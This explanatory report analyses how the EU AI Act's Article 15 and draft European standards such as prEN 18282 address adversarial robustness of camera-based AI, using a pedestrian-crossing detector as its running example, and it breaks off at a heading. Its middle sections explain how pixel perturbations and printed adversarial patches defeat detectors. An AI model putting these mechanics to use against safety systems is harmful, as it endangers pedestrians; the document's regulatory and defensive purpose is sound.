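# How standards define and test the adversarial robustness of AI systems in physical deployment

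## What is adversarial robustness, and what makes a standard harmonised?

Robustness is how well an AI system keeps performing when its inputs or surroundings differ from those its developers expected. Adversarial robustness is robustness to inputs that someone has chosen to make the system fail. Much of the research on such inputs uses altered image files. A system that takes input from a camera, a microphone or a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) is also open to cruder interference. A person can wear a printed pattern, aim a lamp at the lens or play a sound, all without touching the computer. Rain, low sun and a dirty lens can cause similar failures without anyone intending them.

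The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires the systems it classes as high-risk to be robust (Article 15) and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. A standard is a document that sets out requirements or methods agreed by a committee of experts. Only a minority of standards carry legal weight in the EU.

An AI system might use a camera on a pole beside a pedestrian crossing to detect people and keep the traffic lights red for cars while anyone is still on the crossing. If the system misses someone, the cars may get a green light with that person in the road.

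### Perturbations, attacks and patches

Software represents a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels therefore contains about 6.2 million numbers. An image classifier takes this grid and returns one score for each label on a fixed list, such as "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road". The label with the highest score becomes the label for the whole picture. A single label is little use at a crossing, where two people, a pram and a bus may be in view at once, so a detector returns a list of boxes. Each box has a position, a label and a confidence score, and the software discards every box whose score falls below a threshold set by the developer.

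A detector can miss a pedestrian who is there or detect one who isn't. At the crossing, a false detection only holds up traffic, but a missed pedestrian may get hurt. Anyone who reports a detector's failure rate therefore has to state which failure they counted and at what threshold. A pedestrian with a confidence score of 0.45 is missed at a threshold of 0.5 but detected at 0.4.

A perturbation is a change in the input. Natural perturbations are changes that nobody intended, such as fog, glare, blur, wear or sensor noise. In a digital attack, someone alters the data after the sensor has recorded it. In a physical attack, someone alters the scene or the signal on its way to the sensor, so that the sensor records misleading input. The same optical effect, such as glare, can be natural if it comes from a low sun or a physical attack if it comes from a lamp that someone points at the lens.

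The two kinds of glare may look much alike in the picture, but they need different tests. Weather isn't chosen to make the detector fail, so a tester can sample foggy mornings and count how often it does. An attacker searches for the one pattern or angle that works, so a good average over ordinary conditions is weak evidence that the detector will withstand an attack. The threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, which determines what they can search through. A digital attack on the crossing camera requires access to the cable, the network or the computer, while someone can carry out a physical attack from the pavement.

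Much of the research on digital attacks describes the permitted change as a limit on each pixel value. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, the rule is

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every number i in the grid.

A common choice is ε = 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, which lets each number change by at most about 3% of the scale. A person comparing the two pictures will usually see no difference. The changes that obey this rule make up the perturbation set, and a claim of robustness covers exactly those changes.

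Changes this small can work because there are so many of them. Suppose the pedestrian score were a weighted sum of the numbers in the grid, with weight wᵢ on number i. An attacker who lowers every number with a positive weight by ε, and raises every number with a negative weight by ε, cuts the score by ε × Σ|wᵢ|. With six million terms, the total can be large even though each change is tiny. Over small changes, real detectors behave enough like a weighted sum for the method to work. But the attacker needs exact control over every number, and only someone who can alter the data after it leaves the sensor has that control.

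An adversarial patch, by contrast, is a visible printed or displayed pattern that covers part of the scene, and the attacker may change anything within that part. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels covers 10,000 of the picture's 2.07 million pixels, about half of one per cent, and leaves the rest unchanged. But where a white stripe of the patch covers a black coat, the pixel values rise from 0 to 255. Allowing this patch would require ε = 255, which would also allow every possible picture, including one of an empty road, and no detector could be robust to that. A good test result at ε = 8 therefore does not show what happens when somebody walks past in a patterned jacket.

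A patch is best described by its size, shape and position. The patched image is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p, where x is the original image, p is the pattern, and m is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside. This formula describes only the image file. At a real crossing, the attacker chooses ink and cloth, and the pixel values depend on the printer's colours, the folds of the jacket, the light and the distance. A pattern that is 100 pixels wide at ten metres is about 50 pixels wide at twenty.

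A physical attack thus has to work over a range of views, and anyone who claims physical robustness has to state that range and the operating conditions. These are the range of places, light, weather, distances and users that the provider states the system is intended for. Under those conditions, testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack trials in which the system fails in the way they defined beforehand.

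### From a legal requirement to a presumption of conformity

In EU product law, legislators state the result a product must achieve, and engineers write standards that describe how to achieve it and how to check it. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, give lead in food as an example from a mature field. A laboratory tests a representative sample, and the food passes if its lead content is below a set number of parts per million. That limit is an acceptance criterion, which is the result, fixed before testing, that a product needs in order to pass. They think the experts working on the AI Act are unlikely to arrive at similar numbers, because the Act covers such diverse systems and the field lacks decades of product experience.

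A standard with legal effect starts with a request from the European Commission, the EU's executive. In May 2023 the Commission sent one to CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards organisations. The request covers ten areas and lists robustness and cybersecurity separately. The Act places deliberate attacks, such as an attack on a street camera, under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" more narrowly, for errors, faults and inconsistencies.

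JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts. Its experts come from the national standards bodies, and CEN and CENELEC do not pay them for the work. Confidentiality rules forbid them to reveal drafts in progress. Critics have long objected to this secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the matter with the Commission on 27 November 2026.

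A complete draft goes out to enquiry. The national bodies collect comments from companies, authorities and civil society in their countries, send them back and vote. The experts then revise the text. Where countries want opposite things, the experts can look for a compromise or reject a comment, which risks a "no" in the next vote. According to Pouget and colleagues, they may also just leave the disputed material out, and the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission requested. For a subject as unsettled as physical attacks, that seems a real possibility. After the revision the national bodies hold a formal vote, and if they accept the text, CEN and CENELEC publish it as a European standard, with the letters EN before its number. (A draft has prEN.)

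A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of these organisations has written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. It can have this name without anyone having checked its content. The standards blogger adamleonsmith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the organisations could in theory adopt a text that was blank or plainly wrong. The Commission therefore assesses the published standard against its request and against the Act. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Only this citation, not publication, brings the presumption of conformity.

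If a system follows the cited standard, authorities and courts presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. The presumption covers only what the citation covers. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the requirements in the Act, so readers can look up which requirements the standard covers.

The effect of citing a standard can be narrow. The trade portal Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) that the Commission had announced the citation of EN 18286:2026, a quality management standard, on 19 October. A company that follows this standard gains a presumption of conformity for how it organises its work, but not for whether its detector can find a pedestrian in fog.

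Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. The provider, the party that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, may work directly from the legal text instead. It can rely on an international standard, a sector specification or an in-house document, but must then show how that document's requirements relate to the law's. adamleonsmith describes this as a heavier burden of proof in exchange for flexibility.

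However, the provider cannot skip the conformity assessment. The amended Act defines this as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements (law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For some systems, a notified body carries out the assessment. This is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose.

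### International standards, frameworks and certificates

International standards from ISO and IEC have no special effect in EU law by themselves, but they can gain it in two ways. First, under agreements between the European and international organisations, CEN can adopt an ISO text in full as a European standard, and the Commission can cite the result if it fulfils a request. Second, a cited European standard can contain a "normative reference", a requirement that makes another document indispensable. Compliance with that document then counts as a way to meet the requirement. The draft of EN 18286 deliberately avoided normative references and listed related standards in informative annexes. If a robustness standard instead included a normative reference to an ISO/IEC test method, that method could become part of the legal route without appearing in the Official Journal under its own number.

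Many existing international texts would be a poor fit, though. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's in-house science service, explains that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot provide a presumption of conformity. It also finds that international work on AI tends to protect the objectives of the organisation using the AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a road authority could competently manage the risk of its system failing to detect a pedestrian, yet measure that risk only by the cost and bad press, and not by the harm to the pedestrian that concerns the Act.

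ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. It is the international standard people most often mistake for a route to compliance with the Act. An auditor certifies the organisation, and can do so without testing any AI system against physical attacks, such as a patterned jacket worn in front of a camera. The standard also does not satisfy the Act's separate requirement for a quality management system. The European Commission considers its goals and definitions out of line with that requirement, so it asked for a new European standard.

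The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is looser still. It is voluntary, and an organisation can adopt all or part of it. A provider could include work done under either document in its evidence for the EU, but neither is a harmonised standard and neither gives a presumption of conformity.

### The crossing camera as a high-risk system

All this applies to the crossing camera only if the camera is high-risk. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, and its point 2 includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act by a regulation, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment did not change the Annex III list, but it redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if the provider intends it to prevent or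 reduce danger to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The crossing camera meets both tests because it holds cars back when a person is on the crossing.

The amendment also excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation. A provider probably could not rely on this by selling the camera as a way to shorten queues, because another new paragraph removes the exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

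The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) support the same conclusion, although they are still a draft and date from May, before the amendment. Their examples of high-risk systems include one that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights accordingly. They exclude a tool that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering any change. Under the guidelines, assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, so a crossing with an independent second sensor might be harder to classify.

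The European Commission interprets point 2 as making a system high-risk only if the body using it is a "critical entity", one that its member state has formally identified as such under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. Two identical cameras in neighbouring towns could therefore be classified differently, and the provider may not know which of its customers are critical entities. According to the guidelines, a provider can build to the high-risk requirements anyway, and a critical entity can demand compliance in its contract without disclosing its status.

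We assume that the crossing camera's deployer, the party that uses it, is a road authority with that designation. The camera is then still high-risk after the 2026 amendment, and the requirements apply to its provider from 2 December 2027.

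## What does the EU AI Act require?

Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, deals more directly with misleading inputs than the other high-risk requirements that the crossing camera's provider must meet. Its five paragraphs, given in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, contain no pass mark, test method or list of conditions such as fog or glare. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which sorts the Act's requirements by the risks behind them, counts eight requirements in the article. Six address risks specific to AI, such as a lack of robustness or poisoned training data, and the other two concern process and documentation.

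### The five paragraphs of Article 15

Paragraph 1 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three respects throughout the system's lifecycle. The Act does not define "appropriate". Under Article 8, compliance depends on the system's intended purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art. At a crossing, these two criteria can conflict. Protecting pedestrians requires a high level of robustness, but if no detector on the market withstands a well-made patch, the provider can use the state of the art to argue for a lower one.

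Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology (measurement science) institutes. It sets no deadline and does not oblige providers to use the results. It names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, which is where the Act places deliberate attacks. A benchmark for adversarial patches would therefore have to fall under "any other relevant performance metrics".

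Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. The paragraph does not prescribe a metric, so a pedestrian detector's 99% could be the share of pedestrians it found or the share of its boxes that contained a pedestrian.

Paragraph 4 covers natural perturbations, although it doesn't use the term. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies that arise within them or in their environment. The provider has to take technical and organisational measures, which may include redundancy and fail-safe plans. The Act opens with recitals, which explain the law and guide its interpretation but create no duties of their own. Recital 75 gives the example of a system that could safely interrupt its operation when it meets an anomaly or leaves predetermined boundaries. The crossing camera, for instance,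 might hold the cars at red whenever the picture is too dark or blurred to judge. The rest of paragraph 4 deals with systems that keep learning after sale and may take in their own biased outputs.

Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient when unauthorised third parties try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to a list of AI-specific attacks. These include tampering with the training data, breaches of confidentiality and, most important in physical deployment, adversarial examples, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

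That description is not limited to altered files. It seems to cover a jacket printed with a patch designed to defeat a detector, because a camera records the patch and passes it to the model as input. However, Recital 76 shows that the drafters had mainly computers in mind. It mentions training data, trained models and IT infrastructure, but not printed patterns, lamps or sounds.

### Mud or a sticker on the lens

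Suppose the crossing camera misses a pedestrian because something opaque covers one corner of the lens. The failure falls under paragraph 4 if a passing lorry splashed mud on it, because the cause is environmental, and under paragraph 5 if somebody put a sticker there to blind the detector. The image and the pedestrian's injuries may be the same in both cases.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read paragraph 4 of Article 15 as covering unintentional causes of disrupted performance and paragraph 5 as covering intentional ones. In their view, both paragraphs require resilience against such disruptions. Machine-learning researchers would call both requirements robustness, so an engineer who searches the Act for that word could miss the paragraph on attacks.

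Some later papers don't keep to this division. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites Nolte and colleagues but describes robustness under Article 15 as the ability to keep working when users or third parties deliberately try to subvert the safeguards. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) groups data drift, adversarial attacks and component malfunctions under technical robustness. This grouping is convenient for engineers, who may test for all three with the same equipment, but it fits the legal text less well.

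The strictness of the duty differs between the mud and the sticker. The system must be as resilient as possible to the mud, but simply resilient to the sticker. Theectond duty sounds stricter, but the technical solutions need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A provider could argue that few people would bother to attack a pedestrian crossing. An authority could reply that a sticker costs almost nothing and that an attacker will deliberately place it at the corner where it does the most harm, whereas mud from a lorry lands by chance.

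The provider may also be able to comply for the sticker through the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law that sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements. These products probably include a networked street camera. If a high-risk AI system meets that law's conditions, the AI Act treats it as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), copied this rule into the AI Act from the Cyber Resilience Act. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness, so the provider still has to deal with the mud under Article 15. Recital 77 of the AI Act says that the cybersecurity risk assessment should consider adversarial attacks. If assessors do not take that recital seriously, a provider could secure the camera's network connection and never test the camera against an adversarial patch.

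Some cases don't fit clearly under either paragraph. A teenager who puts a band's logo on the lens for fun isn't trying to alter the detector's output, so paragraph 4 would presumably apply, as it would to a shop-bought jacket whose pattern happens to confuse the detector. A factory worker who tapes over a safety camera because it keeps stopping the line does intend to alter the output, but may not count as an "unauthorised third party". The image doesn't show whether someone meant to alter the output, so a cautious provider would test a partly covered lens for both possibilities.

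### How far the duty goes

The qualifier in "as resilient as possible" was added late. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes an earlier draft with an unqualified requirement that systems "shall be resilient" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The final wording is more realistic, since no camera works in every fog, but it doesn't define what counts as possible. If only technical limits count, the provider might have to add a thermal camera that detects more pedestrians in fog, almost regardless of cost. If paragraph 4 only explains the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1, cost and the system's purpose could count as well.

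Article 9, on risk management, supports both readings. The provider must reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", which favours the strict reading. But the provider must also strike an appropriate balance between the measures for the different requirements, and may leave some risk that is "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgment, but before sale it will usually be the provider.

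"Consistently" is ambiguous in another way. It could mean stable over time or even across conditions. Suppose a detector finds 99.9% of pedestrians in clear weather and 90% in fog, and 2% of all crossings take place in fog. Its overall detection rate is

0.98 × 99.9% + 0.02 × 90% ≈ 99.7%.

The detector's average detection rate may stay at 99.7% year after year even though it is 100 times as likely to miss a person crossing in fog as one crossing in clear weather. Paragraph 1 does not make clear whether this consistency over time is enough. Article 9 requires a judgement on the residual risk from each hazard as well as on the overall risk, so a provider that reported only the average would have a weak case for compliance.

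"Lifecycle" leaves open how long the provider remains responsible for performance. Lenses get scratched, and someone may publish a new adversarial patch years after the sale. Nolte and colleagues examine all these terms, partly to help the people who write standards and benchmarks. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds that the Act's definition of robustness and its related provisions are insufficiently specified, and that there is major uncertainty about how detailed the standards will be. Guidance from the Commission could help, but it is not binding, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

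### What the provider must test, disclose and document

The testing duties are in Article 9, and the European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the amended text. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep reviewing them after sale. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. Mud on the lens is clearly such a risk, and an adversarial patch probably is too, because the provider can train the detector on patched images or add a second sensor.

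The provider must test before sale at the latest, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. This is the closest the Act comes to an acceptance criterion, but the provider chooses the figure. For the crossing camera, it might decide to show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. If the test produces no misses at all, the required number of independent crossings n follows from

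(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives n ≈ 3,000. With 300 crossings and no misses, the provider could claim only that the rate is below about one in 100.

A probabilistic threshold suits mud or fog better than an attacker, who can use the same successful adversarial patch every day. The provider might set a maximum attack success rate of 5%, but that figure would hold only for the patches and the attacker's knowledge and resources assumed in its threat model. Article 9 does not mention threat models, so a provider could easily meet its own threshold by testing weak patches. An assessor would then have to object that the threshold did not suit the system's intended purpose.

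Article 13 governs what the provider tells the deployer, and it requires more than the accuracy declaration in Article 15(3). The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that the deployer can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them. They must also state the system's expected lifetime, what maintenance it needs and how often. The road authority should learn from them, for example, that detection gets worse in heavy rain or that someone has to clean the lens every month.

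This duty is awkward to meet when the provider knows of an attack. If the provider has found a patch that defeats the detector, the patch is a circumstance that affects the expected level of cybersecurity, and the road authority needs to know about the weakness. But a full description of the pattern in a manual would help attackers, and Article 13 has no special rule for this. A sensible provider would probably describe the type of attack and the conditions under which it works, but leave out the pattern itself.

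Authorities and notified bodies can see the technical documentation, which gives them more information than the deployer receives. Under Annex IV, it must include at least the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and dated and signed test reports. The provider must also describe its cybersecurity measures and explain why its performance metrics are appropriate for the system. For example, a provider that had tested only tiny digital changes, such as ε = 8, would have to justify that choice for a camera that anyone can approach on the street. A provider that has not applied harmonised standards must instead describe in detail how it met the requirements.

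### Which physical systems are covered

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The crossing camera is high-risk because Annex III lists its use. The annex also covers cameras that identify people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database. According to the European Commission, it does not cover a border gate that only checks a traveller's face against the photo stored in the passport. Article 15 therefore does not require such a gate to resist attacks with printed glasses, at least under the Annex III entry for biometrics.

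Other systems qualify as high-risk because of the product they belong to, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of these laws, or be such a product itself, and the law must require a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of an AI system that times a lift's doors and detects obstacles. The system is a safety component even if its provider intends it only to make the lift run efficiently, because a malfunction could injure someone. A missed detection can count as a malfunction, but the danger must be more than theoretical.

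The July amendment's new definition of "safety component" probably changes the result for few cameras, because the Commission had already interpreted the old definition in much the same way in its May draft. The amendment also adds a narrow exclusion for products that need third-party assessment only because of risks that don't affect health or safety, such as radio interference. These products no longer meet the assessment condition.

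Of the products listed in Annex I, Article 15 applies directly only to those in Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing laws on these products give equal or better protection, and certain requirements in Articles 9 to 15 may then apply to them only in part.

Section B contains the laws on road vehicles, aircraft and trains, among others. The AI Act's classification rule, a new article on real-world testing and some final provisions apply to AI systems covered by these laws, but Article 15 does not. The Act's requirements are supposed to reach these systems through each sector's own rules, because the Commission must take them into account when it adopts certain acts under those laws. A car's pedestrian detector can therefore be a high-risk AI system without its manufacturer having any direct duty under Article 15.

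In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B. This affects one of the clearest examples in the Commission's May draft, a vision system that stops a robot when a person enters its cell. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts (detailed rules it adopts under powers granted in a law). The acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the relevant high-risk requirements and give a consistent level of protection. This is stricter than the instruction for cars and aircraft, which is to take the requirements into account. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can gain a presumption of conformity by using those cited under the AI Act.

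The same pedestrian detector can therefore fall under four different regimes:

| Where the detector works | Legal basis | How Article 15 applies | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Annex III | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Lift door | Annex I, Section A | Directly, subject to any limits the Commission sets | 2 August 2028 |
| Robot cell | Annex I, Section B | Through new requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
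| Road vehicle | Annex I, Section B | Only through vehicle rules | No date for those rules in the AI Act |

The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. Legislators postponed them mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

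A provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A lift manufacturer could use this exemption indefinitely, but for systems intended for public authorities it ends on 2 August 2030. A crossing camera that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain outside Article 15 for more than two and a half years.

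## What do the European draft standards say?

Article 15 leaves pass marks and test methods to standards, but more than three years after the Commission first requested those standards, no harmonised standard on robustness exists. JTC 21, the drafting committee, has circulated a draft on cybersecurity, which deals with attacks, and another on how to score computer vision systems. It started a separate document on robustness only in August 2026.

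### What the Commission asked for

The current request is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It replaced the May 2023 request because the Act had since become law and CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are items 6, 7 and 8 on its list of ten subjects. The standards on all three must be coherent with one another because Article 15(1) requires all three qualities together.

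The instructions on robustness are two sentences long. They require the standards to set specifications for robustness that cover every element of Article 15(4), the paragraph on errors, faults and inconsistencies. The instructions on accuracy are four paragraphs long and contain guidance that has no equivalent for robustness. They define accuracy as the ability to do the task, with a statistical score as only one possible measure. The committee must also require providers to select, declare and reliably measure their metrics, and must supply metrics for particular kinds of system where this is justified.

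On cybersecurity, the standards must cover Article 15(5) and take account of the essential requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act. The 2023 request was more detailed and gave adversarial examples as a way of manipulating trained models, according to the wording reproduced in *Cybersecurity for AI Systems*, a page from StandICT.eu, a project that supports European standards experts. That was a technical error, because an adversarial example changes only the input. The 2025 request avoids the error by referring to the Act.

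The strongest support in the request for a fixed test is a general requirement that all the standards include, "where applicable", testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods of assessing compliance. But this does not guarantee a fixed test. An assessor can objectively verify that the crossing camera's provider has written down a threat model without learning anything about how the detector copes with a patterned jacket. The request also accepts specifications based on a process, so a standard could satisfy it by prescribing steps and leaving every figure to the provider. Experts disagree about whether standards should set thresholds.

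The request defines the "state of the art" as consolidated findings that practitioners accept as good practice, which need not include experimental research. The committee can therefore reasonably leave out a defence against physical attacks that has worked in only one laboratory. It can leave out a new physical attack on the same grounds, even though attackers can use it as soon as it is published.

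The request permits specifications for particular sectors but does not oblige the committee to write a test for pedestrian detectors. At a minimum, the standards must provide a range of technical solutions that a manufacturer can assess for its own system. Each standard must also list, in its Annex Z, any applicable legal requirements that it does not cover. This list should show whether the standard covers Article 15(5), but it may not show whether the standard contains a usable method for adversarial patches, because it lists legal requirements rather than types of attack.

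### Where each document stands

The deadline for all ten subjects was 31 August 2025. The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, it became applicable on 14 October, after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. At the end of October it was still the only standard cited under the AI Act.

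EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act (BSI, *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management*, 2026). The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, whereas the general quality standard ISO 9001 also includes customer expectations. The draft has a clause on verification and validation and an annex on how it works with other harmonised standards, but there is not yet one for robustness.

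The original plan was to cover robustness in a "trustworthiness framework" that would answer items 3 to 7 of the request together, according to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*. Part 2 of this framework, prEN 18229-2, paired robustness with accuracy. An early entry in *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, promised high-level requirements for all sectors and a method for adapting them to particular uses. Such a method might have shown a provider how to turn "resilient to faults" into a test for a street camera in fog. *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), a record from the Serbian standards body ISS, shows that the national bodies commented on a first version of Part 2 until 6 January 2026.

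The committee then split the subjects into Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both. DIN's site has neither a draft nor an abstract of Part 5. The abstract of Part 4, in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, but no longer mentions a method for adapting them.

According to StandICT.eu, Part 2 is now about transparency. DIN seems to have updated the abstract of its entry to match, but not the title, which is still "Accuracy and robustness". The draft DIN offers, dated January 2027, is therefore probably about transparency rather than robustness.

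Other parts are further along. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows that Part 1, on logging, went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months late. The German enquiry on Part 3, on human oversight, ended on 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), dates from May.

| Document | Subject | Latest recorded state |
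|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency, formerly accuracy and robustness | Draft listed with the date January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German enquiry ended 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Begun 4 August 2026 |
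| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Begun 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision | Enquiry draft, March 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry 7 May to 6 July 2026 |

The dates for prEN 18282 come from ISS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for the same draft, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. It shows the draft still at the enquiry stage and doesn't give the result of the vote.

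Six months from the end of the enquiry to publication is quick, partly because CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures for the delayed AI standards in October 2025. Small groups of experienced experts may finish the late drafts, and a standard that passes the enquiry vote can be published without the usual formal vote. The drawback is that the national bodies do not vote on wording that the experts change after the enquiry.

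Even at this speed, Part 5 may come too late for the crossing camera. EN 18286 took about nine months from its enquiry draft to publication and nearly three more to citation. At that pace, Part 5 would have to go to enquiry in December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when the requirements start to apply to the camera. The committee can presumably reuse the robustness half of the old Part 2, but the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, and the Commission would probably have to extend or replace it, as it did in 2025.

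The cybersecurity standard is much more likely to be ready. The provider may therefore have a harmonised standard for deliberate attacks, such as a sticker on the lens, well before it has one for natural interference, such as mud.

### The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282

The free sample of prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026) contains the contents list, the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions. It gives only headings and page numbers for clauses 5 to 12, which contain the requirements. DIN sells the full draft for at least €149.80 (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). In 2024 the Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, but prEN 18282 is still a draft and not yet a harmonised standard.

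The draft covers five groups of AI-specific attacks and weaknesses: poisoned training data, poisoned models, adversarial examples or model evasion, breaches of confidentiality, and model flaws. It leaves conventional cybersecurity, such as the camera's passwords and network connection, to other standards, so a secure network does not count towards meeting this one.

The draft has no normative references, so it cannot make any ISO/IEC test method part of the legal route to compliance. Any testing it requires must be in its own text.

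Four principles in the introduction govern how to read the draft:

1. It applies to high-risk AI systems, and other providers can use it too.
2. It complements conventional cybersecurity and the Act's other requirements and does not replace them.
3. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative measure and justify it in the technical documentation.
4. No set of measures removes every risk, and the draft gives no guarantee against all possible attacks.

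The third will probably matter most for the crossing camera. Its provider could argue that no defence against patches is reasonably attainable for the camera's detector and add a thermal sensor instead. That might well be the safer design. But a provider could use the same principle to justify something much weaker, and an assessor would have to decide whether the justification is good enough.

#### From circumstances to measures

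Clauses 6 to 10 form a sequence, which would run roughly as follows for the crossing camera. The provider starts with the circumstances, here a camera above a public street where anyone can walk into view. It then looks for vulnerabilities, such as a pedestrian score that drops sharply when certain high-contrast patterns appear. A matching threat is a person who prints one of those patterns on a jacket. The provider next decides whether the resulting risk is relevant and, if so, selects measures. The headings also provide for links between vulnerabilities, threats and measures, so an assessor should be able to trace each measure back to the reason for it.

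A provider could most easily exclude a physical attack when it moves from identifying threats to assessing risks. If it decides that nobody would bother to attack a crossing, it may have little left to defend against or test. The draft's definitions do not help. The draft adopts the AI Act's general definition of risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm, but it defines "cybersecurity risk" separately as loss or disruption caused by an incident. A note taken from an information security standard adds that threats may "cause harm to an organization".

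The note refers to organisations, which leaves out an injured pedestrian. The introduction does mention harm to health and safety, and clause 9.3 links these risks to the system's wider risk controls, so the committee clearly has people in mind as well. But the note repeats the weakness that the Joint Research Centre found in international AI standards, and a provider could use it to rank an attack by its cost to the road authority.

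Clause 10.3, on adversarial attacks and model evasion, sorts measures under five verbs: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The provider of the crossing camera could prevent some attacks by training the detector on patched images. It could detect others by comparing the camera's output with a thermal sensor's, and respond by holding the cars at red while the two differ. It might resolve the weakness by retraining the detector on the pattern that evaded it. The draft defines control as limiting or managing the consequences of attacks over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable risk. A permanently longer red phase at a crossing with repeated attacks might qualify.

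#### What the headings reveal about testing

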